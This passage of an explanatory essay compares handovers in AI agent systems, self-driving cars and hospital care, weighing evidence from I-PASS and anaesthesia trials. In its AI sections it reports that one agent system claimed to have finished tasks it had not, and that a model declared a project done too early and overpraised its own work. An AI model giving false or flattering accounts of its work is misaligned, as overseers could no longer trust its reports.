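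A second objection is that evidence goes out of date. Fencing deals with this by making the check part of the action, and CFRC partly does so by waiting for live confirmations. But CFRC's contract stays frozen while the plan runs, and its formal guarantee requires what Deng and colleagues call tenure isolation, which presumably means that nobody else interferes during that time. If the user emails the receipt herself in the meantime, the agent may send it again.

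### What the contract leaves out

The hardest objection to answer is that a check can only look for what someone thought to include. Deng and colleagues audited this part of their system by comparing its contracts with the lasting changes that each task required. The contracts included 62 of 68, or 91.2%. The six missing changes were updates that the request implied without naming the thing to be updated. Later stages blocked the work in four of these cases. In the other two, the system reported that it had finished when it hadn't.

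The rest of the audit went better. All 50 confirmed choices were recorded correctly, and none of the 50 accepted plans made an unsupported change, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of a few per cent. The formal guarantee has the same weakness as the audit, because it ensures only that a successful run satisfies the contract, and this covers what the user asked for only if the contract is complete. Freezing a contract stops the incoming model from dropping an obligation, but it also keeps out any obligation the software missed.

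The contract isn't entirely independent of accounts, either. For the more structured tasks, fixed rules work out what is owed by comparing the request with the available tools. For conversations with customers, a prompted language model does this instead, and it can misread a conversation just as the incoming model can. A customer may also mention something important that doesn't correspond to any tool, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no reliable way to record it.

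Maat's rules have similar gaps. A false statement passes if it doesn't break a rule, and a rule that checks the wrong field may never trigger an alert. Elina therefore warns against taking the absence of an alert as proof that the work is correct. The agent may have corrected the error itself, or the error the rule was meant to catch may never have occurred in the trial.

One improvement would be to show the contract to the user or the outgoing party before freezing it. The user in the invoice example could see "send the receipt" on the list and add that her accountant needs a copy. This takes only a moment, but it works only while one of them is still available to ask.

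## The case for fewer handovers

Procedures, conversations and contracts can all make a handover safer, but each can miss something. There is less to miss if the same person or program keeps the task, so some designers first ask whether the handover is necessary.

Even a small risk of loss at each handover adds up over many handovers. Suppose each one has an independent 2% chance of permanently losing something important. The chance that everything survives *n* handovers is 0.98ⁿ, or about 82% after ten and 36% after fifty. Cutting the fifty to twenty-five raises the chance to 60%, about the same as halving the risk of each one. In practice, some losses are not permanent, because somebody may notice the gap later. The calculation also assumes that people handle rare handovers as well as common ones, which Google found reasons to doubt.

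### Google's commuters

By the autumn of 2012, Google's self-driving project had software good enough to lend to employees outside the project. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), written while the project was still part of Google, describes how volunteers drove a Lexus to the freeway, merged, settled into a lane and switched on the self-driving feature. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time, ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew they would be on camera.

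The volunteers loved it. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But the volunteers broke their promise to watch the road. One of them turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

Waymo attributes this to how quickly people come to trust technology that works. If that is right, improving the software makes takeovers rarer but also leaves the driver less ready for them. If takeovers happen a tenth as often but the driver is ten times as likely to mishandle each one, the system is no safer. This is a reason to remove handovers completely rather than just make them rarer.

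Google chose to build cars that need no human intervention. It had considered features to keep drivers engaged, but it knew of studies in which some drivers took up to 17 seconds to respond and take control. It also doubted that a driver who had just taken over would understand the traffic well enough to make the right decision. Another reason was to help people who cannot drive. Urmson (2015), in *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes*, described the goal as a vehicle that could "shoulder the entire burden of driving". Fortune (2015) reported that the prototype had no pedals or steering wheel.

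The commuter test is weak evidence. Google did not say how many people took part or how many stopped paying attention, and it was explaining its own business strategy. Still, the participants were employees who were on camera and had promised in writing to behave, so ordinary customers would probably be no more careful.

Makers of cars that hand control back to the driver can cite the same test, which showed that even a partly automated commute left people less tired. They can also object that Google's volunteers had to be ready at any moment, whereas a system that gives several seconds' warning and monitors the driver requires less of them. A car with no driver to fall back on also takes longer to develop, because it has to handle every situation itself, even if only by stopping somewhere safe.

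Google's test cars still needed human drivers in the meantime. Consumer Watchdog's *Google Car's Computer Got Smarter In 2015*, a copy of a news report, says the cars handed control to test drivers seven times less often in late 2015 than a year earlier. That is good progress, but Google had designed its product to work without handovers years before its test cars could.

### Decisions nobody wrote down

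The case for fewer handovers is a little different for AI agents, because they don't get bored. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, worries about the decisions an agent makes without mentioning them.

Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines asking an agent to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The agent assigns the background to one sub-agent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and produces scenery from Super Mario, while the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two results.

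Copying the user's request to both sub-agents would help, but Yan, one of Cognition's founders, doesn't think it is enough. In a real job the request is usually a long conversation, and the lead agent may have learned important things while deciding how to divide the work, so he recommends sharing full trajectories. Even then, two sub-agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, and Yan warns that "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." The bird and the background, for example, may end up in different visual styles.

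This makes it hard to fix handovers with better notes. For example, an agent writing code has to decide what the code should do with an empty input, and it probably wouldn't think to report that decision. The next agent could find the decision by reading the code, but only if it knew to look.

Yan's default is a single agent that does everything in order, so each action can take account of the earlier ones. He also describes a handover that developers have already removed. In 2024, many programming tools had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model sometimes misread a slightly ambiguous description and made the wrong edit. By 2025, one model usually did both jobs.

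A single agent still runs out of context on a long job. Yan suggests having another model compress the history into its key details, events and decisions, which he admits is "hard to get right". This is compaction, so his design also includes a handover.

### Anthropic's reply, a day later

The day after Yan's article appeared, Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts sub-agents to look into different parts of it at the same time. On the company's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the work and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

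The comparison overstates the team's advantage, because the team also used more computing. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On a public test of finding obscure information, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent with the same budget might have closed some of the gap. Anthropic would presumably answer that it divides the work because a single context window can't hold that much.

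The early versions had the trouble Yan predicted. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic taught the lead agent to give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Anthropic also recommends letting sub-agents save some results as files and pass on only a reference, so the lead agent doesn't have to retell their findings.

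The two companies disagree less than the titles suggest:

| Kind of work | Yan | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up many separate facts | A sub-agent can answer a well-defined question, but several at once may contradict one another | Several agents searching at once |
| Writing a program whose parts must fit together | One agent | Most programming is a poor fit for several agents |
| Work too long for one context window | One agent, with a model that compresses its history | Save the plan outside the window and start fresh sub-agents when needed |

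The difference between searching and programming makes sense. If two searchers return conflicting facts, the lead agent can compare them before anything depends on either. But two programmers build their conflicting choices into the code, and other code soon relies on both.

### Cognition changes its mind, partly

By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents after all. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that agents writing code in parallel had still not caught on, but that a narrower arrangement worked, in which one agent writes and the others advise.

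One of those others reviews Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. It works best when it starts without any of Devin's history, which is surprising given Yan's earlier advice to share everything. It has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it may question a choice that Devin accepted because the user asked for it. Its nearly empty context window also helps it notice subtle faults. Devin then decides which reported bugs to fix, using its fuller knowledge of what the user wants.

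These are Cognition's figures for its own product, and Yan gives none for a reviewer that had seen the history. But they suggest that a system can benefit from a newcomer's fresh look without handing over control, because Devin keeps the job throughout.

When Cognition let a small, fast model consult a stronger one, the small model wasn't good enough at knowing when to ask for advice or what to ask about. Yan found it better to send the stronger model the full history with a broad question such as "what should I do?" Consultation worked well when both models were strong.

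Cognition has also built a manager version of Devin that divides a large job among child Devins. The managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context for, and wrote as if the children had all the information they had. Klein and colleagues described people making the same mistake. The children presumably write code too, which departs somewhat from the single-writer rule. Yan says Cognition is still working on these problems.

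### Handovers that designers cannot remove

Some handovers are unavoidable because nobody can do everything alone. A surgeon can't also give the anaesthetic, and a ship on a long voyage needs more than one watch. Keeping a tired nurse on duty to avoid a handover might do more harm than the handover would. People who cut the number of handovers still have to do the remaining ones well.

AI agents reach this point when their context windows fill up. In November 2025, Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.5 fell short when it had to work across many context windows from only a brief request, such as to build a copy of the claude.ai website. In some sessions, it tried to build too much at once and ran out of room halfway through a feature. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spent a lot of time getting the basic program to work again. Later in a project, it might see how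 much already worked and declare the job finished. Compaction, which summarizes earlier work, did not prevent this because the summaries weren't always clear.

Anthropic's remedy starts with a special opening session, which prepares records for all the later ones:

- **A feature list.** For the claude.ai copy, this had over 200 entries, each with steps for testing it. Every entry starts out as "failing".
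- **A progress file.** Each session adds what it did.
- **A version history.** Git, a standard tool for programmers, stores successive versions of the code with a note on each change, so a new session can see what its predecessors altered.
- **A start-up script.** This launches the program, so that no session has to work out how.

Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic employees, set out what each later session does:

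1. It confirms which folder it is in and reads the progress file.
2. It runs the start-up script and a smoke test, a quick check that the program basically works.
3. It picks one feature that still fails.
4. It builds the feature and tries it out in a web browser.
5. If the feature works, it saves the code to the version history and marks the feature as passing.

If any features remain, another session starts from the first step. The smoke test has to come before any new work, because an agent that adds code to a broken program can no longer easily tell which faults it inherited and which it caused. In the version of the routine on walkinglabs, a teaching site, the agent must repair a program that fails this test before doing anything else.

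This design borrows from all the other views. The order of steps is fixed, the progress file gives the predecessor's account, and the smoke test checks whether the program matches it. The feature list is probably the cleverest part, because a session inclined to call the project finished finds a long list of features that nobody has yet shown to work. But the list's quality depends on the session that wrote it. Wilson said that listing hundreds of features at the start could commit later sessions to mistaken design decisions, much as a frozen contract can.

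Better models have since made some of these handovers unnecessary. In a March 2026 article, Anthropic says that Opus 4.5 had largely stopped rushing to finish as its context window filled, so the company dropped full resets from a newer design and let the agent work in one continuous session with compaction. Prabaker and Wilson date the change one model later, to Opus 4.6. They warn that compacted summaries lose information and can drift.

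The newer design added a different handover, from the agent that builds a program to one that tests it, because agents tend to praise their own work. Anthropic gave a one-sentence request for a video game maker to a single agent and to a team with a planner, a builder and a tester. The single agent's version looked plausible, but the characters didn't respond to the controls. The team's game was playable, but cost more than 20 times as much. The size of the benefit is uncertain because this was a single comparison, judged by the system's own developer. With Opus 4.6, the tester was no longer worth its cost on tasks that the builder could do reliably alone, though it still helped with harder ones.

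### Where the four views part

People who want fewer handovers think that even a careful one does some harm, because the outgoing party never passes on everything they know. Supporters of procedures, conversation and checks mostly attribute the harm to bad handovers, and some think a good one can help because the incoming party may notice something the outgoing party missed. To test these claims, researchers have to compare work with and without a handover, as well as good handovers with bad ones. Studies of operations in which one anaesthetist replaces another allow the first comparison.

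They also disagree about how much time a handover needs. Rehearsed calls and automatic checks can be very short, but Google objects that a driver may grab the wheel quickly and still need much longer to understand the road. If so, a study that measures only how soon drivers touch the wheel will make handovers look safer than they are.

Yan's two articles differ on how much history to pass. In 2025 he wanted agents to share full trajectories, but the best reviewer he found in 2026 started with none. Both may be right, because an agent that continues the work needs to know the decisions behind it, while one that judges the work may do better without knowing them. Developers who rely on contracts would pass on what is fixed and what must still be delivered, and let the incoming agent look up the rest.

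Doubts and prohibitions are the hardest things to pass on because they often leave no trace in the work itself. A form can have a line for them, and a colleague can explain how worried to be. A contract can forbid deleting a folder, but it can't easily express a hunch that the last test passed by luck. Keeping the same agent avoids the problem only until compaction summarises the warning. Anthropic's Managed Agents service stores the full log outside the context window, so the agent can reread the original wording, provided something prompts it to look.

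## Do better handovers, or fewer, prevent harm?

The largest studies of better handovers and of fewer handovers come from hospitals. Researchers taught ward doctors a standard handover and counted medical errors before and after. They also compared surgical patients whose anaesthetist changed during the operation with patients who kept the same one.

### The five parts of I-PASS

I-PASS is a format for hospital doctors changing shifts. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* points out that the doctor on night duty has more patients than usual, doesn't know most of them and gets less supervision. She therefore has to accept a lot of unverified state. The letters stand for five items, shown here with an invented patient:

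| Item | What it might contain for a child with asthma |
|---|---|
| **I**llness severity | She is the sickest patient on the ward tonight |
| **P**atient summary: a short statement, the events before admission, the course in hospital, the current assessment and the plan | Eight years old, admitted this morning after two days of wheezing, now improving on inhaled treatment every two hours, which should soon become every four |
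| **A**ction list | Listen to her chest at ten o'clock |
| **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans | If she needs oxygen again, go back to treatment every two hours and call the senior doctor |
| **S**ynthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor restates the case |

The fourth item passes on a decision that someone made while there was time to think. If the girl needs oxygen at three in the morning, the night doctor won't have to work out a plan from the notes.

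In the last step, the incoming doctor has to ask questions and show an understanding of the material, as HealthDay's *Better Physician Communication at Shift Change Reduces Errors* describes it. The night doctor might say that the girl is improving but still needs watching, and that she will examine the girl at ten and increase the treatment if the girl needs oxygen. The outgoing doctor would then notice that the night doctor had left out the call to the senior doctor. The outgoing doctor may overestimate how much got across, and a summary in the night doctor's own words gives more information about what she understood than readback would.

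### Fewer errors at nine hospitals

The best-known evidence comes from children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Starmer, Spector and colleagues measured errors at each hospital for six months, spent the next six introducing the I-PASS handover program, then measured errors for another six months, at the same time of year as the first period. The two measurement periods covered 10,740 admissions.

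A research nurse at each hospital searched patients' records, incident reports and the accounts of nurses and residents for possible errors. Two doctors then decided whether each incident was an error and whether it had harmed the patient, without knowing if it happened before or after I-PASS was introduced.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
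| Harm caused by errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from treatment without an error | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23%, and the harm they caused fell by 30%. Handovers took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4).

The improvement varied by type of error. Medication errors were the largest group, and their decline could have been due to chance, although HealthDay gives wrong prescriptions as an example of what the programme reduced. Errors in taking a patient's history or examining the patient fell from 43 to zero, which seems too large a drop to be due entirely to better handovers.

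Error rates fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals and rose slightly at two others. One hospital began with 54 errors per 100 admissions, more than twice the average, and ended with 30. Without that hospital, the overall fall would have been about 17%.

### What else could have reduced the errors

The study had no comparison hospitals without I-PASS, and Starmer and colleagues accept that they can't prove I-PASS caused the improvement. Other changes at a hospital during that year, such as extra staff or a campaign on another kind of error, could have contributed. Hospitals may also have been getting safer already. And a ward that has an unusually bad six months will tend to do better later, even if nobody intervenes.

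The design does make some explanations unlikely. Because the study compared the same months of the year at each hospital, the season can't account for the difference. The hospitals started in three waves, so a single national event probably can't either. Harm that involved no error stayed about the same, which suggests that the nurses weren't just recording less in the second period. But the nurses knew which period they were in, and the two doctors could judge only the incidents the nurses had found. The doctors' agreement on whether an incident was an error and had done harm was also only about halfway between chance and perfect.

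Even if the programme caused the whole improvement, the format was only one of its seven parts. The residents also had a two-hour workshop on teamwork and handovers, an hour of role-play and a computer course. Senior doctors learned how to teach the method, watched residents hand over and gave them feedback. Each hospital also ran a campaign with a logo and posters.

Any of these might have reduced errors by itself. A resident who learns to speak up about a mistake can do so at any time of day, and people usually take more care when a senior colleague is watching. *Handoffs, safety culture, and practices* (Lee, Phan and colleagues, 2016) gives this some support with a survey of 885 US hospitals. Where staff said they got more feedback about errors, they also thought that handovers lost less information. The survey recorded only opinions, though, and can't show whether the feedback or the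 better handovers came first.

Training and observation could therefore account for anything from a little of the 23% to nearly all of it. Some signs suggest that the format alone isn't enough. Written and spoken handovers improved at all nine hospitals, including the three without a significant fall in errors. Similarly, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that eight of the nine parts of the handover it measured among orthopaedic surgeons were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and complications hadn't changed significantly. Perhaps these outcomes depend too little on handovers for a study of that size to detect a difference.

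### I-PASS in more hospitals

Starmer, Spector, O'Toole and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, later introduced the programme at 32 hospitals, for adults as well as children. The share of spoken handovers with all five items rose from 20% to 66%. Good restatements by the incoming doctor rose from 31% to 83%, so most doctors can evidently learn this step.

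Healthcare Innovation's *Study* (2022) describes a 47% fall in reported handover-related harm to patients. This figure counts only harm that someone linked to a handover, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 30%. It is also weaker evidence, because the residents themselves reported the events (ACP Hospitalist, *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation*, 2022). After months spent improving handovers, they may have been slower to blame one for harm, or quicker to notice a bad one. Outside experts also coached each hospital and reviewed its figures every month, so this study can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the attention either.

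Landrigan, who worked on the nine-hospital study, makes a stronger claim in *I-PASS Reduces Harm and Improves Communication*. He expects 30% to 50% fewer harmful errors in almost any setting "when this program is implemented effectively". That condition makes the claim hard to test, because people can blame a disappointing result on poor implementation. Implementation usually takes two or three years.

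In *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit*, Perez D'Empaire and Amaral (2017) consider the nine-hospital study the best evidence for a standard format but doubt that every hospital could reproduce such a complex programme. Most of the evidence comes from doctors in training, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* treats as an open question whether more experienced doctors would keep using the format.

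### Surgery with and without a handover

Anaesthetists used to assume that handing over a patient during surgery was "care neutral" as long as they passed on enough information, according to Jones, an anaesthetist quoted in Lawson Research's *Handover of anesthesia care associated with adverse patient outcomes*. Jones and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption using health records from Ontario, Canada.

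The study covered 313,066 adults who had major surgery between 2009 and 2015. In 5,941 cases, or 1.9%, one anaesthetist left and did not return, and another finished the operation. The replacement had to submit a special billing code to get paid, so the records should include most of these handovers. Within 30 days, 44% of the patients with a handover had died, returned to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the others.

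The two groups were very different to begin with. Operations with a handover lasted 321 minutes on average, and the others 199. Urgent cases made up 42% of the first group and 27% of the second. To correct for such differences, Jones and colleagues used each patient's age, illnesses, hospital and operation to estimate *p*, the chance that the patient would have a handover. They then weighted each patient who had one by 1/*p* and each patient who didn't by 1/(1 − *p*).

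Suppose one in twenty operations of a certain kind has a handover. The patient who had the handover counts 20 times, and the other nineteen count about 1.05 times each, which also totals 20. After weighting, the two groups should be similar on everything that went into the estimate.

The gap shrank from 14.1 percentage points to 6.8, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 4.5 to 9.1. This would mean one extra patient with a bad outcome for every 15 handovers. More patients also died within 30 days, 3.9% instead of 2.7%.

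Adjusting for the recorded differences removed about half the gap, and adjusting for unrecorded ones, such as whether the surgery was already going badly, might have removed more. The complications give some reason to suspect that such differences remained. Even after weighting, serious wound breakdown was more common with a handover (6.4% against 3.5%), and so were unplanned returns to theatre (3.1% against 1.3%). Both presumably depend more on the surgery than on who gives the anaesthetic. Jones and colleagues regarded these comparisons of single complications as exploratory.

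In an earlier American study, *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care*, 9.4% of patients who kept the same supervising anaesthetist died or had a major complication in hospital, compared with 21.5% of those with three or more changes. After adjustment, each change raised the odds by only 7%. Three such changes would increase the risk from 9.4% to only about 11%, so differences between the patients and their operations explain most of the gap.

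### A trial that chose patients at random

Meersch and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning patients to have a handover or not. Their HandiCAP trial enrolled 1,817 seriously ill adults at 12 German centres before major surgery expected to last at least two hours.

Of the patients assigned to a handover, 30% died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication within 30 days, compared with 33% of those assigned to keep the same anaesthetist. The difference was 2.5 percentage points in favour of handovers, with a confidence interval from 6.8 points in their favour to 1.9 points against.

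Handovers in this trial may therefore have helped, made no difference or done a little harm. But even the worst figure in that range, 1.9 extra points of harm, is well below 4.5, the bottom of the Ontario range. If the Ontario handovers did cause that much harm, the German ones were safer.

### Why the two studies can disagree

| | Ontario | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients | Adults having major surgery, often urgent if there was a handover | Seriously ill adults with scheduled surgery, assigned at random |
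| When | Time not recorded | First handover typically 144 minutes into the anaesthetic, with no nights or weekends |
| To whom | Another fully qualified anaesthetist, whose experience was not recorded | Another trainee or specialist working under a supervisor |
| How | Not recorded | No standard protocol, but instructions on what to pass on |

The most important difference is probably how patients were chosen. An operation that runs into trouble takes longer, so it is more likely to outlast the anaesthetist's shift. Jones and colleagues adjusted for how long an operation took, but not for why it took that long or when it started. In the German trial, difficult operations were equally likely to be in either group.

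The German patients may also have been better protected during handovers, because a supervisor who already knew them could have stayed on. Meersch-Dini, the trial's lead researcher, told the seminar series Rethinking Clinical Trials that one anaesthetist stays in the room while a supervisor covers three or four theatres. In Ontario, one doctor usually looked after one patient directly, and that doctor left at the handover. The American study counts against this explanation, because it found about the same rise in odds when the staff in the room changed as when the supervisor did.

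The trial's handovers may have been unusually good, too. Meersch-Dini said her team told staff what information to pass on, but let them do it in their usual way. According to the European anaesthesia society ESAIC, she also told a conference that the anaesthetist in the room didn't know whether a patient was in the trial, but the supervisor did. Supervisors might therefore have watched trial patients more carefully.

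Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes*, combined 14 studies, including both of these, and estimated that the risk of death or complications was 44% higher with a handover. But 13 of the 14 were based on past records, a weakness that combining them doesn't remove, and the German trial supplied only 1,772 of more than a million patients.

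The results also varied far more than chance would explain. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* found no link in American patients, while *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults* found more deaths after handovers among heart surgery patients in Ontario.

The 44% figure looks doubtful. Zou and colleagues describe it as an adjusted figure from eight studies, but the main adjusted estimates in those studies range from an 11% reduction to a 44% increase, and the highest comes from only 927 patients. Their average should be well below 44%, so the calculation probably included some unadjusted figures.

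### What follows for procedures and for fewer handovers

I-PASS gives some support to using a fixed procedure, but shared understanding may explain part of the benefit, because the doctors practised talking as well as filling in a form. The German trial suggests that a protocol may prevent little harm in some settings, since handovers without one did no detectable harm in that trial.

A handover format may be more useful on a ward than in an operating theatre because the incoming doctor can check less. In the nine-hospital study, a resident took over about 11 patients in one session, which at 2.5 minutes each is nearly half an hour, and couldn't examine them all straight afterwards. An anaesthetist takes over one patient, who is a few feet away and connected to monitors.

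The German trial weakens the claim that every handover does harm. Jones and colleagues recommend avoiding unnecessary handovers until there is better evidence, which seems sensible when the operation has ten minutes left and the anaesthetist isn't exhausted. Perez D'Empaire and Amaral describe a study in which intensive-care patients were less likely to die when their night doctor had not looked after them during the day. Those doctors ordered more tests and changed more treatments, perhaps because they saw problems that the day team had missed. The study, done at one hospital, was observational and so has the same weakness as the Ontario study, but its result was in the opposite direction.

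### Why these results say little about emergencies

Most of these handovers were planned. In the hospitals described in *Handover of anesthesia care is associated with an increased risk of delirium*, day anaesthetists handed over unfinished operations between three and four in the afternoon, so they could presumably wait for a calm moment. The German trial left out nights and weekends, and the nine-hospital study of I-PASS left out intensive-care units.

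The Ontario records include urgent operations, and the added risk was not significantly different for these. But the handover in an urgent operation can still be unhurried. The billing code shows only that a second anaesthetist took over. It doesn't show whether the first went home at the end of a shift or fell ill while the patient was bleeding.

None of these studies shows what works when the incoming party has only seconds. A 2.5-minute handover is short for a ward, but the Turkish Airlines captain had 13 seconds between taking control and the end of the recording.

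### A trial that would settle it

A large enough trial could test both better handovers and fewer handovers. Researchers would randomly assign some hospitals to use I-PASS during surgery. The other hospitals would get the same workshops, observation and posters, but no fixed format. Within every hospital, researchers would also randomly assign which operations had a handover, this time including nights and weekends. The people judging the outcomes would not know which hospitals used I-PASS or which operations had a handover.

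Comparing patients with and without a handover would show whether handovers cause harm. If they do, comparing that harm between the two groups of hospitals would show whether the format reduces it, separately from any effect of training and observation.

If 30% of patients have a bad outcome without a handover, the trial would need about 17,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 32%. That is more than nine times as many as in Germany. Detecting a two-point difference between the hospital groups in the effect of a handover would take about four times as many patients, and more still because patients in the same hospital tend to resemble one another. The Ontario study included about 52,000 patients a year, so a trial across a whole province could probably enroll enough patients.

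Researchers couldn't ethically choose patients at random to get a new anaesthetist during a cardiac arrest. They would have to test those handovers in a simulator, with the alarm already sounding when the second anaesthetist walks in.

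## How much time does the incoming party need?

Researchers have tested sudden handovers in driving simulators for more than a decade. A volunteer does something else while the car drives itself, then an alarm sounds and they have a few seconds to deal with whatever is on the road. How long people need depends on what counts as taking over. Drivers can put their hands on the wheel long before they steer steadily, and they may start steering before they know what the cars around them are doing.

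To give the driver more time, the car has to detect trouble further away. At 120 km/h, it covers 100 metres in three seconds and 333 metres in ten.

### Taking hold of the controls

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues had 32 BMW employees ride in a simulated car at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. They told the volunteers that the driving system was flawless and that they didn't need to watch it unless it signalled them to take over, then gave them a visual search task. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved and revealed a crash in the volunteer's lane. An alarm sounded at the same moment, either five or seven seconds before the car would hit the wreck. The middle lane was empty, but the volunteers had to check that for themselves.

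They had their hands on the wheel after about 1.5 seconds, as Lu, Coster and de Winter note in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017). Their first deliberate action took longer. Gold and colleagues ignored small movements and counted only a steering angle of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way:

| | Five-second warning | Seven-second warning |
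|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration, after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration, driving by hand throughout | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The last row comes from a second group, who drove the same road themselves and met the same crash without an alarm. The peak acceleration, which includes braking and swerving, measures how violent the manoeuvre was. Drivers who had been out of the loop made much harsher manoeuvres. Even with a seven-second warning, which left them more time to act after their first input than the manual drivers had with five seconds, their peak acceleration was about twice as high.

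Only a minority of drivers looked over their shoulder into the blind spot before changing lanes. The rest avoided a collision because no other car was there. Three drivers with the shorter warning made an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

The analysis included only 28 automated drives and 13 manual ones, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the experiment shows fairly clearly that taking hold of the controls quickly doesn't ensure a good takeover.

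### Steering steadily

Drivers take much longer to settle down after taking over when nothing is about to hit them. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) reported on 37 experienced drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The car drove itself at 70 miles per hour, then switched its automation off for a minute at a time. It did this every six minutes on one drive, and on another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for at least ten seconds.

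For about ten seconds after a switch, the drivers made few steering corrections. Then they made many, and the car wandered more within its lane. Their steering became stable only after 35 to 40 seconds, long enough for a car at 120 km/h to travel 1.2 to 1.3 kilometres.

Gold's drivers were braking or steering within four seconds, probably because their situation was more urgent. On a gently curving motorway, a driver loses little by doing nothing for a few seconds, so the ten-second lag doesn't show that people can't steer sooner. The later wobble is more worrying, because it appeared after the drivers had started to correct the car's path.

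Drivers did better when the automation switched off at regular intervals. When it switched off because they had looked away, they kept looking around erratically for up to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues admit that switching the system off every six minutes isn't a practical way to keep drivers alert. Announcing a handover well in advance might give drivers some of the same benefit.

### Understanding the scene

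Psychologists use the term *situation awareness* for perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Steering data can't measure this directly, because a driver may follow a lane perfectly without noticing a van coming up behind.

Lu and colleagues used video clips to measure how much time the incoming party needs. They showed 34 people animated motorway scenes lasting one to 20 seconds, viewed from the driver's seat with mirrors. Each scene had four or six other cars. After each clip, viewers placed the cars on an overhead diagram to show their final positions and marked each one as faster, slower or the same speed.

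Viewers placed the cars more accurately as the clips lengthened, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgments of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip. They glanced at the mirrors less often as time went on, which fits the idea that people first work out where the cars are and then study individual ones.

A driver about to change lanes needs to know how far away another car is and how fast it is approaching. A car 40 metres behind is harmless if it is slower, but if it is closing at 30 km/h, it will arrive in less than five seconds.

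Watching a clip is different from driving, though, and nothing in those scenes was about to go wrong. To test whether a hazard would make viewers concentrate more, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) added a stopped car in the viewer's lane in *Take over!*, which shares its title with Gold's study. Their 32 viewers had to choose between swerving left, swerving right, braking and doing nothing, and then rebuild the scene.

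A hazard made almost no difference to how well participants rebuilt the traffic scene, except with the one-second clip. There it made them worse, probably because they stared at the stopped car and didn't look at the rear-view mirror in time. This is unfortunate because a driver with only one second is the most likely to have to swerve.

The same study gives a reason not to demand 20 seconds for every handover. Viewers who rebuilt the scene well were more likely to choose the right manoeuvre, but the correlations were only low to moderate. Someone who has spotted a clear lane on the left can avoid the crash without knowing how fast a car on the right is going, but they may need that information for whatever happens next.

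Together, the experiments suggest very different distances for different parts of the job:

| What the driver has managed | Time | Distance at a steady 120 km/h | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | About 1.5 s | 50 m | Gold and colleagues |
| First deliberate braking | 2.1 to 3.1 s | 69 to 103 m | Gold and colleagues |
| Placing the surrounding cars | 7 to 12 s | 233 to 400 m | Lu and colleagues |
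| Judging their relative speeds | 20 s or more | At least 667 m | Lu and colleagues |
| Steering steadily | 35 to 40 s | 1.2 to 1.3 km | Merat and colleagues |

These results come from different people doing different tasks, so they aren't stages that every driver passes through in order. But they support Google's view that a driver can respond quickly and still not understand the traffic.

### The average driver and the slow one

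Most studies measure only how soon the driver acts. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 of them. Average takeover times ranged from under a second, for people told to brake at a bright red stop sign, to almost 20 seconds, for people who saw a one-minute countdown. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when the warning used sound or vibration. Holding a phone or tablet slowed them down, as did any task that occupied their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

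People also tend to use the time they are given. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found these averages for the most common time budgets:

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left to act |
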